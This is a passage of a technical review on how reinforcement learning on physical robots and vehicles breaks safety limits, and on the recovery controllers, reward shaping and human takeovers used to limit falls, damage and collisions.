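# Constraint violations when robots and vehicles learn by reinforcement learning

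## Why learning by trial and error breaks physical limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller, called a policy, is a learned rule that turns what a machine senses into its next action. Each action brings a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Engineers use reinforcement learning for walking robots, robot arms and road vehicles. Most train the policy in simulation and then copy it onto the machine. Learning on hardware, which is rarer, means updating the policy from data the physical machine collects.

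A constraint violation is any moment at which a machine breaks a stated limit, whether or not a part fails. For example, a motor must stay within its torque and heat limits, a walking robot should stay on its feet, and a car should keep to its lane and hit nothing. A fall in simulation wastes only a moment of computing time, but a real robot that falls may need a new leg. Someone also has to reset it before the next attempt, returning the machine and its surroundings to a valid starting state. Because the machine learns by trial and error, practitioners need ways to reduce this harm. They use recovery controllers that take over near danger, human takeovers, fixed limits, and command filters that change a policy's commands as little as possible to keep the machine within its limits.

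### One robot learning to walk

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot for researchers who have so far worked only in simulation. It weighs 1.2 kg and has a motor at each hip and knee. Its policy receives 24 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the rotation and acceleration of the body, and the direction of the goal) and returns eight target positions, one per joint. The reward at each step is the distance the body has moved in the intended direction since the previous step, and it does not account for torque, temperature or impact.

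At the start, the policy contains no information about which joint positions produce walking and which slam a foot into the floor. It gets that information through exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. With Soft Actor-Critic, one of the two learning algorithms in the study, the robot began with 2,000 random actions, which took about four minutes. Lupu and colleagues reduced the number from the software's default of 5,000, partly because random actions could damage the robot, and performance was about the same. With the other algorithm, SARSA(λ), the robot kept taking random actions throughout the trial. At each half-second decision, it had a 0.255 probability of choosing randomly among eight leg movements, or roughly 2,400 random choices in an 80-minute trial. Both algorithms produced a walking robot within about an hour.

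Random actions strain a machine more than their size suggests because the usual method adds new, independent noise to every command, so a joint may reverse direction several times a second. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own robot projects, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) warn that the resulting jerks can damage gearboxes and motors, and that a robot that hasn't learned to balance soon damages itself by falling. Raffin (2025), in *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, a doctoral thesis from the German Aerospace Center, puts "exploration-induced wear and tear" first among four challenges of learning on hardware.

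Even a careful learner can avoid only some bad actions. Many algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action, and Ibarz and colleagues point out that these estimates need bad experience as well as good, because an algorithm trained only on successes has nothing to compare them with. In their grasping experiments, they tried to keep successes and failures roughly equal in number. A failed grasp does little harm because the object drops back into the bin, but a walking robot would have to fall to provide the same kind of data.

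A badly chosen reward can make matters worse by encouraging failure. Raffin gives the example of a task that imposes a penalty at every time step and ends when the robot either reaches the goal or fails. Falling over immediately stops the penalties, so a policy that falls quickly may score better than one that keeps trying to reach the goal. More training does not fix this, because the reward favours falling.

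### Violations after training

A policy can also break limits after training, but for different reasons. If it was trained in a simulator, it may fail on the physical machine because the two behave differently, a problem called the reality gap. Ibarz and colleagues, who worked on legged robots, attribute most of this gap to poor models of the motors and to delays that the simulator left out. Some of their robots passed every safety check in simulation but occasionally misbehaved in the real world. When this happened, separate checks on torque, power and self-collision shut the robots down.

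The Open Ant compares performance in simulation and on hardware on a small scale. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation and ran ten of them on the robot for ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation ranked sixth on hardware, and some of the weaker ones tangled the robot in its power cable far more often. Earlier policies had moved forward in simulation by jittering the feet very fast and sliding, which the simulator's contact model allowed but the real floor did not.

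The machine also changes after training ends. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on a gripper's fingers lowered the success of their best grasping policy by 5% within 800 grasps on a single robot. They also report that, in extreme cases, a walking policy can stop working after a few weeks. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) attributes similar changes in two-legged robots to impacts that alter joint friction, although the robot in that work kept walking without retuning.

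Interpreting any safety result requires knowing whether it counts violations during training or only those by the finished policy, because a robot can fall hundreds of times while learning a policy that rarely violates its limits. Falls in a simulator require no repairs, but a physical robot may need them, and its falls are the main drawback of training on hardware.

### Limits as a budget

The standard way to write limits into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the algorithm maximises reward while an expected cost stays under a set budget:

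maximise R(π) subject to C_k(π) ≤ V_k, for k = 1, …, K

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its cumulative reward, C_k(π) is its cumulative cost for limit k, and V_k is the maximum allowed for that cost. For example, C_1 could count falls, and C_2 could count the moments when a knee exceeds its rated torque. The cost can be a total per task, a discounted total or an average.

Ibarz and colleagues prefer setting constraints to subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a penalty's weight needs careful tuning, whereas a constraint doesn't affect the pursuit of reward while it is satisfied. In their walking experiments, they constrained the roll and pitch of the robot's body. A robot that stays within both limits throughout training stays upright, but limits that are too tight slow learning.

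A limit on the expected number of failures still allows some, which is a problem for hardware. If the limit is 0.01 expected falls per episode (one attempt at the task), a policy that exactly meets it still has ten expected falls in 1,000 episodes. That many is a nuisance with a 1.2 kg robot but may end the project with a full-sized humanoid or a car. Counting falls also gives the same weight to a robot that sinks to its knees and one that lands on its head, unless the designer grades falls by severity. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, makes the penalty proportional to the damage, but the damage is simulated.

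The violation budget in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) applies to the policy that solves the problem, and many algorithms reach such a policy only at the end of training. Suppose a robot at first falls in every second episode and improves steadily until, after 1,000 episodes, it falls in one out of a hundred. Its final policy meets a budget of one fall per hundred episodes, but the robot has fallen about 255 times during training. On hardware, what matters is the total violations across every policy that ran on the machine, and the CMDP as usually stated doesn't limit that total.

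### Limits that nobody wrote down

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, set constraints among nine obstacles to using the method outside simulation. An extended study, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, kept the nine and added experiments. Besides constraints, the list has:

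- learning from few samples
- delays in sensors, motors or rewards
- large numbers of inputs and outputs
- states that the sensors do not fully reveal
- rewards with several aims or a poor specification
- the need to act fast
- training from fixed logs
- policies that operators can understand

Several features of real systems make physical limits harder to keep. A sensor reading can arrive too late for the robot to recover, and ordinary sensors don't measure how worn a gear is. Real systems also lack a separate training environment, so the machine has to behave acceptably while it is still learning.

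The CMDP requires someone to state the limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed in 2019 that the people who run a system often take its safety limits for granted and never specify them. Logs of past operation do not fill this gap, because competent operators rarely break the limits. An algorithm trained on such logs therefore has almost no data on the violations it most needs to avoid.

Many engineers would add a watchdog, a separate controller that overrides the policy when a limit is near. Both papers warn against relying on one, and the 2020 study describes "degenerate solutions which lazily rely on the watchdog". If an override doesn't reduce the reward, a reckless command that the watchdog catches scores as well as a careful one, so training doesn't discourage it. The resulting policy is safe only while the watchdog works, and any fault in the watchdog exposes all of the policy's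 bad habits at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest making the learned controller aware of the constraints as well.

The experiment on constraints used a cart that swings up and balances a pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. Two leading algorithms of the time trained on each machine for 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds, while the software counted violations. The cart had limits on its position, its acceleration and the speed of the pole near balance. The quadruped had limits on joint angles, joint speeds, uprightness and the force on its feet, and the humanoid had further limits on blows to the head and torso. A single setting between 0 and 1 controlled how tight all the limits were. Tighter limits led to more violations, and the cart's violations clustered in the swinging phase.

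All four machines were simulated, and the learners ignored the constraints. The experiment therefore defines the problem and gives a way to measure it, by how often a learner that pursues only reward violates a given constraint. It gives no evidence of how often a physical robot would violate that constraint, or of how well any method prevents violations.

### From violation to damage

Impact is the most visible way that trial and error breaks physical limits. *SafeFall* (2025), a protective system for full-scale humanoids, grades a fall by the peak contact force, the torque at the joints and the reaction force the joints carry. The last two matter because the force of a blow to a hand or hip travels inward and can break a part far from the point of contact. Humanoids are also the machines most likely to fall early in training, which is one reason so few learn on hardware. Hu, Shi and colleagues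 (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, note that the usual precaution, hanging the robot from a fixed gantry, restricts its movement and drags it about before the policy has stabilised. They chose their own robot, which was 0.56 m tall, partly because its motors could run for over an hour without overheating.

A robot can overload its motors without falling. When it stands, the torque on each knee is the weight that knee supports multiplied by the horizontal distance from knee to foot. For the Open Ant on two legs, with the lower leg at 45 degrees, Lupu and colleagues calculate 0.66 newton-metres, within the motor's nominal 0.82. A cheaper version of the robot needs 0.54 newton-metres, but its motors have a nominal torque of 0.28. Ordinary walking therefore requires nearly twice the motors' continuous rating, and exploratory actions can increase the load further.

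The excess turns into heat. After the cheaper robot repeatedly gave overheating warnings, the team loaded both versions until their joints stalled and commanded a steady downward torque for an hour. One of the cheaper robot's knee motors reached its 72°C cutoff and shut down after about 30 minutes. The stronger motors, which have an 80°C cutoff, kept running. Because this was a stress test, the result doesn't show how long a robot would last while learning.

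Learning by trial and error can gradually wear out a robot even when no single action looks dangerous. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to play video games by moving a real joystick. Its policy can choose only among 18 joystick commands, none of them harmful. Yet extended use wore out the plastic gears of the servo motors, loosened screws and in one case broke a plastic connecting part. The joystick later wore out too, which surprised the team because people use the same model for years. The damage came from motor settings outside the policy, which made each movement too abrupt. With gentler settings, a servo that failed to reach its target drew a surge of current and needed a manual reboot. The team added software that releases the motor for a millisecond when the current passes a threshold. With this software and metal gears, the experiments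 ran for about 145 hours without human intervention.

### What the damage costs

Few papers count breakages, and fewer count the hours lost to them. The Open Ant study, one of the better records, reports one broken leg in 15 trials totaling 20 hours of learning on hardware. The team replaced or repaired the leg within 10 minutes and continued. (The paper attributes the break to SARSA(λ) in one place and to Soft Actor-Critic in another, and mentions a missing screw that may have shifted the load.) During earlier development, Lupu and colleagues also saw a fractured hip cover, cracked leg housings, a cracked shell and feet with holes worn through them, but they give no totals. Most interruptions in the trials occurred because the robot wound itself up in its cable and a person had to untangle it.

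The clearest figure on how often falls cause damage comes from a robot that was not learning at the time. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) records 38 falls on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads, with two hardware failures, both from loose screws and glue. After most falls, the robot was running again in three to five seconds. This is encouraging for light, sturdy machines but provides little evidence about heavier ones. A policy in early training may also fall more often and more awkwardly than a finished one.

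Other work mostly describes the repairs and human labour in words, and seldom reports them in a results table. Ibarz and colleagues mention costly repairs, manual interventions and the long-standing practice of having one person watch each robot. Raffin lists broken actuators and manual resets among the problems of learning on hardware and, in the preface, thanks the colleagues who helped repair the robots. Recent work does not always supply the missing counts either. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls during training, but on a simulated quadruped, and leaves hardware to future work.

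### Why the counts do not compare

Researchers who do report violations measure them differently. The definition of a fall varies. Hu and colleagues declare a failure when the humanoid's torso pitches beyond a threshold or when the supporting arm senses a large sideways force, which may happen before the robot would have hit the ground. The period over which falls are counted also varies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports falls over 28 to 45 minutes of data collection per task, excluding time for automatic repositioning and battery changes. The rate per hour of total laboratory time would be lower, and a rate per metre walked would give another figure.

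A takeover, in which a human supervisor seizes control from the policy, reflects the supervisor's judgement that trouble was coming. With the same policy, a nervous supervisor takes over more often than a relaxed one and sees fewer collisions. Some takeovers prevent a violation, some come too late, and some interrupt a manoeuvre that would have ended well.

The number of violations counted per second or per time step depends on how often the software checks. The Open Ant accepts commands every 0.05 seconds, while its Soft Actor-Critic policy acts every 0.12. A knee that stays over its torque limit for 0.6 seconds would count as 12 violations at the shorter interval and five at the longer, and the software would miss a spike between two checks. In such a count, one long overload can outweigh a dozen falls, or the reverse, depending on which limits the designer included.

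Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers count violations of each constraint separately, both during and after training, instead of relying on one total. Separate counts distinguish a hot motor from a broken leg, but they don't show how much worse one is than the other. There is therefore no common scale for judging whether a method that halves falls on a robot is safer than one that halves takeovers on a car.

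## Recovery controllers for walking robots

A recovery controller takes over when the robot is close to falling and returns it to a stable state, so the policy can try uncertain actions without every mistake ending in a fall. The designer must choose when the recovery controller takes over and when it hands control back. It has to take over early enough to prevent a fall, but if it does so too often, the policy has little to learn from.

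### The switching rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, a 2022 study led by Google researchers, sets out a rule for when a quadruped's recovery controller takes over. The failure set contains the states that count as a fall, which in simulation were all states with the robot's body less than 0.1 m above the ground. The recovery controller takes over in the trigger set, which contains the failure set and a margin around it, so the controller acts while it can still prevent a fall.

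The simplest rule would give the recovery controller control inside the trigger set and the policy control everywhere else. But a robot that has only just left the trigger set may go straight back in when the policy resumes, and control then switches back and forth. The team therefore added a condition for handing control back. The software predicts the robot's next w steps under the policy's own commands, and the policy resumes only if none of the predicted states lies in the trigger set. The recovery controller acts at time t if either condition holds:

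- s_t ∈ C_tri
- it acted at t − 1, and the predicted states s_{t+1}, …, s_{t+w} enter C_tri

Here s_t is the robot's current state, C_tri is the trigger set, and each predicted step covers 0.016 seconds. The prediction comes from a simplified physical model of how the forces at the feet move the body. The software makes this check only after the recovery controller has acted, so the policy can still explore close to the trigger set.

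An earlier method, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), estimates danger with a neural network instead of a physical model. The network estimates Q_risk(s, a), the discounted probability of a future violation after action a in state s, and a recovery policy acts whenever this estimate exceeds a threshold. The network learns first from recorded examples of violations and then from the robot's own experience, so nobody has to specify the dangerous states by hand, which helps when the input is a camera image. The only physical test did not involve balance. A da Vinci surgical robot arm had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles, and *Recovery RL* achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

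### One decision on the Unitree A1

The Google team's physical robot was a Unitree A1, a quadruped that weighs 12.7 kg. A state belongs to its trigger set if it meets any of these conditions:

- body height below 0.2 m or above 0.3 m
- roll or pitch above 0.26 rad (about 15 degrees) in either direction
- sideways speed above 0.5 m/s
- roll rate above 0.5 rad/s

Suppose the body is 0.26 m high, leans 0.12 rad to the left and drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s. All three values are within their limits, but the robot is also rolling further left at 0.6 rad/s. This exceeds the limit on roll rate, so the recovery controller takes over. At that rate, the lean would have passed its own limit of 0.26 rad about 0.23 seconds later, so the controller starts earlier than it would with only the limit on angle.

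A moment later the roll rate has fallen to 0.4 rad/s, and the robot has left the trigger set. With w = 10, the software predicts the next ten steps, or 0.16 seconds, under the policy's commands. If the predicted roll rate climbs back to 0.55 rad/s at the sixth predicted step, the recovery controller keeps running and the software checks again at the robot's next step. The policy resumes once all ten predicted states are outside the trigger set.

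For every step under the recovery controller, the software records the policy's proposed action in the training data and subtracts 1 from the reward. A command that triggers the recovery controller therefore scores worse than a similar command that does not. This penalty addresses the problem with watchdogs that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described, in which a policy learns to rely on the override.

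### Results on the robot

The A1 learned three tasks. In the efficient gait task, it did not fall in 45 minutes of training and ended up using 34% less energy than its standard trot. In the catwalk task, which rewards placing the left and right feet close together, it did not fall in 29 minutes and narrowed its stance by 40.9%, to 0.09 m. In the hardest task, balancing on two diagonal legs, it fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes. Yang (2022), the study's lead author, reports four falls in the blog post *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*.

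These times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper's abstract gives 115. The paper does not explain the difference, though the times for the separate tasks cover only data collection. Both totals are short for measuring how often a robot falls. If falls happen at a constant rate, 74 minutes without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall every 25 minutes.

In efficient gait, the easiest task, the share of steps under the recovery controller also fell during training, from 20% to almost zero. In two-leg balance, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%. Because the recovery controller was still in charge most of the time when training ended, the low number of falls in two-leg balance is weak evidence of how safe the policy would be alone.

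The team also tried Recovery RL on the catwalk task, for a single policy update of 4,000 steps. The robot did not fall with either method, but the Google team's recovery controller acted in 6.8% of the steps and Recovery RL's in 75.6%, which left the policy in control for about 3,730 and 980 steps respectively. Recovery RL was probably at its most cautious here, because the Google team had trained Recovery RL's danger estimate in simulation on a policy designed to cause violations, whereas the original method keeps correcting the estimate with new data.

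### What the hardware results leave untested

The team disabled forward prediction, the main new part of the switching rule, on the A1 robot because it needed too much computing. They set w to zero and fixed each recovery at one second. The hardware results therefore support combining a trigger set with a fixed recovery time, but they do not show that predicting the robot's motion prevents falls outside a simulator.

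The A1's recovery controller was also conventional rather than learned. The team tuned it in simulation, and it worked better on the robot than a neural network did. The researchers suggest that having fewer adjustable settings made it less susceptible to a reality gap.

The team first calculated the trigger set from where the A1 would have to step to stop itself from falling. They then ran a random policy on the real robot and adjusted the set's limits until the recovery controller could keep the robot upright. The fall counts cover only training, not this tuning. For two-leg balance, the team first trained the policy in simulation because learning from scratch needed too many steps.

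Most of the competing methods have no hardware results because, according to the team, none of them could complete the ten attempts needed for one policy update without a fall. This suggests that the recovery controller made a large difference, but its size can't be measured without fall counts. Every method also benefited from the setup, in which the policy chose quantities such as stepping frequency and foot placement, and a conventional controller calculated the motor torques. With this setup, even random choices produce something like a step, which is much gentler than random joint movements.

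### The price of longer prediction

In simulation, the team could vary the prediction length. The table shows results for the catwalk task on a simulated Laikago, a 24 kg quadruped, with about 13,600 attempts per setting.

| Method | Falls | Uses of recovery controller | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction (w = 0) | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 steps | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
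| 15 steps | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Lengthening the prediction from 0 to 20 steps reduced falls by 63% and mean reward by 84 points, or about 6%. The drop in reward is uncertain because results varied by around 300 points between runs at both settings. Reward was also highest at five steps rather than at zero, although falls had barely changed by then. The loss of practice is clearer, since the recovery controller acted 83% more often at 20 steps than at zero.

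Enlarging the trigger set was a worse trade-off than lengthening the prediction, which delays the return of control to the policy after a dangerous moment. With the prediction at ten steps, halving the limits on sideways speed and roll rate reduced falls from 335 to 275 but also reduced reward from 1,575 to 677. The recovery controller now took over in more ordinary moments and interrupted many movements that the policy needed for the task.

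The paper includes a bound on how much an inaccurate prediction model can worsen the robot's tracking of a planned path. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes linear dynamics, but the dynamics of legged robots are approximately linear only over short intervals. The result does not bound the number of falls.

### Letting the robot fall

Another approach is to let the robot fall and have it stand up again. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained an A1 from scratch without a controller to prevent falls. An attempt ended when roll or pitch passed 30 degrees, about twice the angle that triggered recovery in the Google study. A separate learned policy then put the robot back on its feet.

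The robot learned to walk within 20,000 control steps in all four runs on flat ground. At 20 steps a second, that is about 17 minutes of data, or 20 minutes including resets and other delays. It also learned to walk on a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail in about the same time. Unlike the Google policy, its policy set target angles for all 12 joints directly, although the team kept those targets close to a standing pose.

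The approach still required a protective shell on the robot and foam tiles on the indoor floor to guard against damage. The team also lowered the robot's default stance after early trials because this led to fewer failures. The reward had to be corrected too. It originally measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body, so the robot dived onto its head because falling that way counted as moving forward fast. Measuring speed along the ground removed this incentive. The paper does not report how often the robot fell, so its results cannot show how many falls a recovery controller would have prevented.

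In a follow-up, *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) estimate that each fall by a similar small quadruped, the Unitree Go1, takes 5 to 10 seconds of training time, in addition to any physical damage. Thirty falls would take at most five minutes. Their method penalises large joint movements at first and relaxes the penalty as the robot learns to predict the effects of its actions. After about 80 minutes of training, the robot reached 0.62 m/s, compared with 0.44 m/s for the method from *A Walk in the Park*. They acknowledge that their method does not aim to prevent every failure and that this could be a more serious problem for larger robots.

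### Changing the reward near a limit

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, worked with such a robot, the 60 kg Unitree B1. Their method, ROGER, has no recovery controller. It changes the reward during learning, so that speed counts for less as the robot approaches a limit:

R = (1 − Δ) · speed − Σ λ_i · p_i, where Δ = min(Σ (p̃_i / τ_i)², 1)

Here p_i is the robot's roll or pitch, and τ_i is the limit for that angle. p̃_i is an estimate from recent attempts, with a margin of three standard deviations. The weights λ_i divide Δ between the penalties in proportion to (p̃_i / τ_i)², so the angle closer to its limit gets more weight.

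For example, suppose both limits are 0.2 rad, as in the study, and the estimates are 0.1 rad for roll and 0.06 rad for pitch. Then Δ is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, so speed has a weight of 0.66, roll 0.25 and pitch 0.09. If the roll estimate reaches 0.2 rad, speed has no weight, and the policy can improve its score only by reducing tilt. The designer still has to choose the limits, but doesn't have to choose the penalty weights.

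The physical B1 completed five trials without falling. Each trial consisted of 300 attempts and lasted almost an hour. The robot's roll and pitch stayed below 10 degrees. It was walking at 0.1 m/s after about ten minutes and at 0.3 m/s after about 40. A wheeled 15 kg frame with slack ropes was there to catch it if it fell. The researchers say the frame did not help the robot balance, and the robot had to drag the frame along.

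This is strong evidence that a heavy quadruped can learn without falling, but it doesn't establish that ROGER alone was responsible. The B1's controller produced a rhythmic leg motion from the start, and the sideways hip joints stayed fixed. Exploration changed the controller's parameters once per attempt, which avoids the jerks caused by adding noise to every command.

In simulation, the robot tilted more than 30 degrees when it used the same controller with a reward for speed alone, so the controller's smooth motion was not enough to prevent large tilts. A carefully tuned fixed penalty, also tested in simulation, was almost as safe as ROGER, with three violations in 25,000 steps against one in 50,000. ROGER had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching 0.6 m/s against about 0.3 m/s with the fixed penalty.

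The method also depends on the robot not losing its balance suddenly. The method's weights change only as the estimates from earlier attempts change, and it has no way to prevent a fall after a single bad action. On a simulated one-legged hopper, ROGER reduced violations but could not rule out falls.

### Learning from steps the policy did not control

A recovery controller also distorts the training data. Suppose the policy proposes a lunge, the recovery controller makes the robot crouch instead, and the robot stays upright. If the software records the lunge with the good outcome, as in the Google study, the next update may make lunges more likely. The penalty of 1 counteracts this error but does not remove it.

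The distortion matters most for on-policy algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. A common correction weights each action by the policy's probability of choosing it, divided by the probability under the controller that chose it. This does not work for a recovery controller that always gives the same action in the same state, because it has no spread of probabilities to compare with.

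*SafeExplorer* (July 2026) avoids the comparison by leaving the recovery steps out of the sum that updates the policy:

∇J = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · r(τ) ], summed over steps with s_t in the safe region

Here, π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy assigns to its action, and r(τ) is the total reward for the whole attempt. A recovery affects r(τ), so the policy learns that its earlier actions led to the recovery, but it receives no credit or blame for actions it did not take. The paper proves that this gradient is unbiased for the return of the policy and recovery controller working together. The full algorithm adds a better estimate of the value of states where recovery begins and a term that trains the policy to copy recovery actions only when the recovery succeeded.

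All the tests were simulated. Compared with PPO, a standard algorithm that ran without a recovery controller, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls on a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on a four-legged robot called Ant and 21 times fewer on a Unitree Go1. These ratios apply only if a recovery controller already exists. Counting the falls from training that controller reduces them to 21.3 for HalfCheetah, 2.0 for Ant and 2.8 for the Go1. The Go1 still fell 830 times while training with SafeExplorer, far more than most owners of a physical robot would accept.

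The same experiments tested the Google study's penalty rule without its forward prediction. The Go1 fell 5,410 times with this rule, compared with 17,458 times with PPO, but Ant fell about 55,000 times, compared with 38,000 with PPO. Ant's recovery controller succeeded in only 70% to 91% of its attempts when the researchers tested it separately. Another simulated walker, with even weaker recovery controllers, had about three times as many falls as with PPO. The researchers therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before training a policy with it.

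The same lead author had already tried a recovery controller on hardware in *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which took policies trained in simulation and continued training them on a Unitree Go2 quadruped. The team froze the original network and trained only a small correction to it, which cut the number of adjustable parameters by about 99%. In trotting, ordinary retraining caused an average of 14.25 failures per run. Adding the recovery controller reduced this to 7.5, and adding the small correction as well reduced it to zero. For jumping, the averages were 69, 17.5 and 2, although elsewhere the paper reports 27 with the recovery controller alone and no failures with the full method.

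The paper does not make clear whether those failures happened on the robot or in a simulator, and its section on physical experiments gives no failure counts. It reports that the jumping reward improved from −19 to −7 in an hour, compared with about −15 for ordinary retraining with the same recovery controller, and that the robot's foot-contact pattern became 9% more consistent. The team had to define the safe region by hand because the boundaries it learned in simulation did not match the physical robot.

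## Human takeovers and resets

A legged robot can often recover its balance by itself, but a car that drifts out of its lane may have to steer back into traffic it has not yet learned to handle. Road experiments therefore put a person in the driver's seat. Each takeover keeps the car safe and gives the learning algorithm evidence that the policy was doing badly.

### Learning to drive in 15 minutes

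Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, gave the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, on a full-sized car. They used a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg electric two-seater, and taught it to follow its lane along 250 m of private road. The policy received the image from one camera, the speed and the steering angle, and it returned a new steering angle and a target speed. Training repeated four steps:

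1. The car drives itself, with random noise added to the policy's commands.
2. When the car leaves its lane and can't recover, the safety driver takes over, which ends the episode. Exceeding 10 km/h also ends it.
3. The driver returns the car to the centre of the lane, which takes about 10 seconds.
4. Meanwhile, the on-board computer makes 250 updates to the policy, which takes about 25 seconds, and the next episode begins.

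The reward is forward speed, so the total for an episode roughly equals the distance the car covers before someone intervenes. Nobody has to measure the car's position in the lane or choose a penalty for leaving it.

One version learned from raw pixels and, after 35 episodes and 37 minutes of training, drove the road with one takeover. The other used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short lists of numbers. After 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training, it drove the whole road without a takeover. Over the same distance, a policy that always drove straight needed 11 takeovers, and a random one needed 34. Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each version, so the figures do not show how often training would succeed.

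The car covered 195.5 m in training with compressed images, or about 18 m per episode. Even at half the speed cap, it would cover the full distance in less than two and a half minutes. Most of the 15 minutes was therefore spent on updates, repositioning and other stops, and the driver had to be present throughout.

The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as another driver wanting to use the road. The safety driver could then discard the episode and restore the policy to its state before the episode began, so that the algorithm would not treat good driving as a mistake.

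### Noise that a driver can anticipate

The random noise changes gradually, which makes it gentler than the independent noise that shakes a robot's joints:

x_{t+1} = x_t + θ(μ − x_t) + σε_t

Here x_t is the current noise, μ is its long-run average, θ sets how strongly it returns to that average, σ sets the size of new disturbances, and ε_t is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. In their simulator, Kendall and colleagues used θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. If the noise is at 0.5 and μ is zero, the next value is 0.2 plus or minus a random amount, typically around 0.4. Steering commands run from −1 to 1, so a change of that size is a large swerve. The team adjusted the noise for the real car.

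A high θ and a low σ keep the car close to the policy's output, so the driver can anticipate its movements, but the algorithm collects data on few alternatives. With a larger σ, the car tries a wider range of actions and is harder to predict. A driver who can't tell whether a swerve will continue has good reason to intervene early, and doing so cuts short the exploration that the noise was meant to provide.

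The learning signal also weakens as the policy improves. On the 250 m test road, the random policy needed a takeover every 7 m, while the policy trained from pixels needed only one over the full distance. If a policy needed only one takeover every 100 km, an afternoon of driving would provide almost no information about its remaining mistakes. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that very good driving will require a more informative reward.

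### Takeovers as labels

A takeover can provide more information if the software also records what the driver did. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-DSAC, a method that stores the policy's proposed action and the human's action for the same state during a takeover. It then trains a value estimate towards −1 for the policy's action and +1 for the human's, with no other reward, and trains the policy to choose actions with high values.

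Most of the data has no label because nobody intervened when it was recorded. The algorithm gives each unlabeled action a value based on what followed, discounted by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.9, an action that leads to a state where the policy's next choice is worth −1 gets −0.9, and the action before it gets −0.81 (ignoring a small term that encourages varied actions). The policy can therefore learn to avoid situations that lead to takeovers, as well as the mistakes that the driver corrected.

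The team trained an unmanned ground vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. For the first 10,000 steps, its behaviour was close to random and the driver took over often. The takeover rate fell between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, though the vehicle's speed still oscillated. The takeover rate rose sharply near 50,000 steps, when the team introduced more complex traffic, and was falling again by 60,000. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the training route without help, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on.

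Li and colleagues put the training time at about two hours, but they set its length at 100,000 steps, which takes 2.8 hours at ten actions a second. The rise near 50,000 steps also shows a limit of the takeover rate as a measure, because a harder road can raise the rate while the policy is still improving.

They compared H-DSAC with other methods only in simulation, where they could count collisions:

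| Method | Steps | Steps driven by a human | Collision cost in training | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no human | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,940 | 7.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 1.1 |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 0.67 |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Human alone | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 |

SAC is Soft Actor-Critic, HG-DAgger imitates human corrections, and PVP is the earlier method that supplied H-DSAC's labelling scheme. H-DSAC's safety cost per step was about a twelfth of SAC's, but a human drove for about 30% of those steps. Its result is also too close to PVP's to tell them apart, given the variation between runs. These results suggest that the human prevented most of the collisions and the new algorithm contributed little to safety during training. Even a human driving the whole time had 23 collisions, so H-DSAC was already fairly close to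 what its supervisor could achieve.

### What a takeover count hides

For the campus run, the paper charts the takeover rate but gives no figures for near misses or the supervisor's workload. If the car passes a cyclist with 10 cm to spare and the driver doesn't react, the near miss doesn't count as a takeover. If the driver brakes at the last moment, that counts the same as a cautious correction made well in advance.

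The driver's workload also doesn't fall as quickly as the number of takeovers. After the vehicle could finish its route alone, training continued for about 20,000 steps, or 33 minutes, and the driver still had to watch the road throughout, ready to brake for a pedestrian. Li and colleagues describe continuous supervision as a heavy demand that complicates larger deployments.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger set of takeovers, with 11,162 usable recordings from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The reasons varied. In the raw logs, 35.8% of the problems concerned navigation, such as failing to follow a right-turn instruction, 33.5% concerned lane changes and 22.3% concerned obstacle avoidance. A missed turn, which may be harmless, adds as much to the total as a dangerous error such as driving towards a street cleaner.

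### Moving the trial and error off the road

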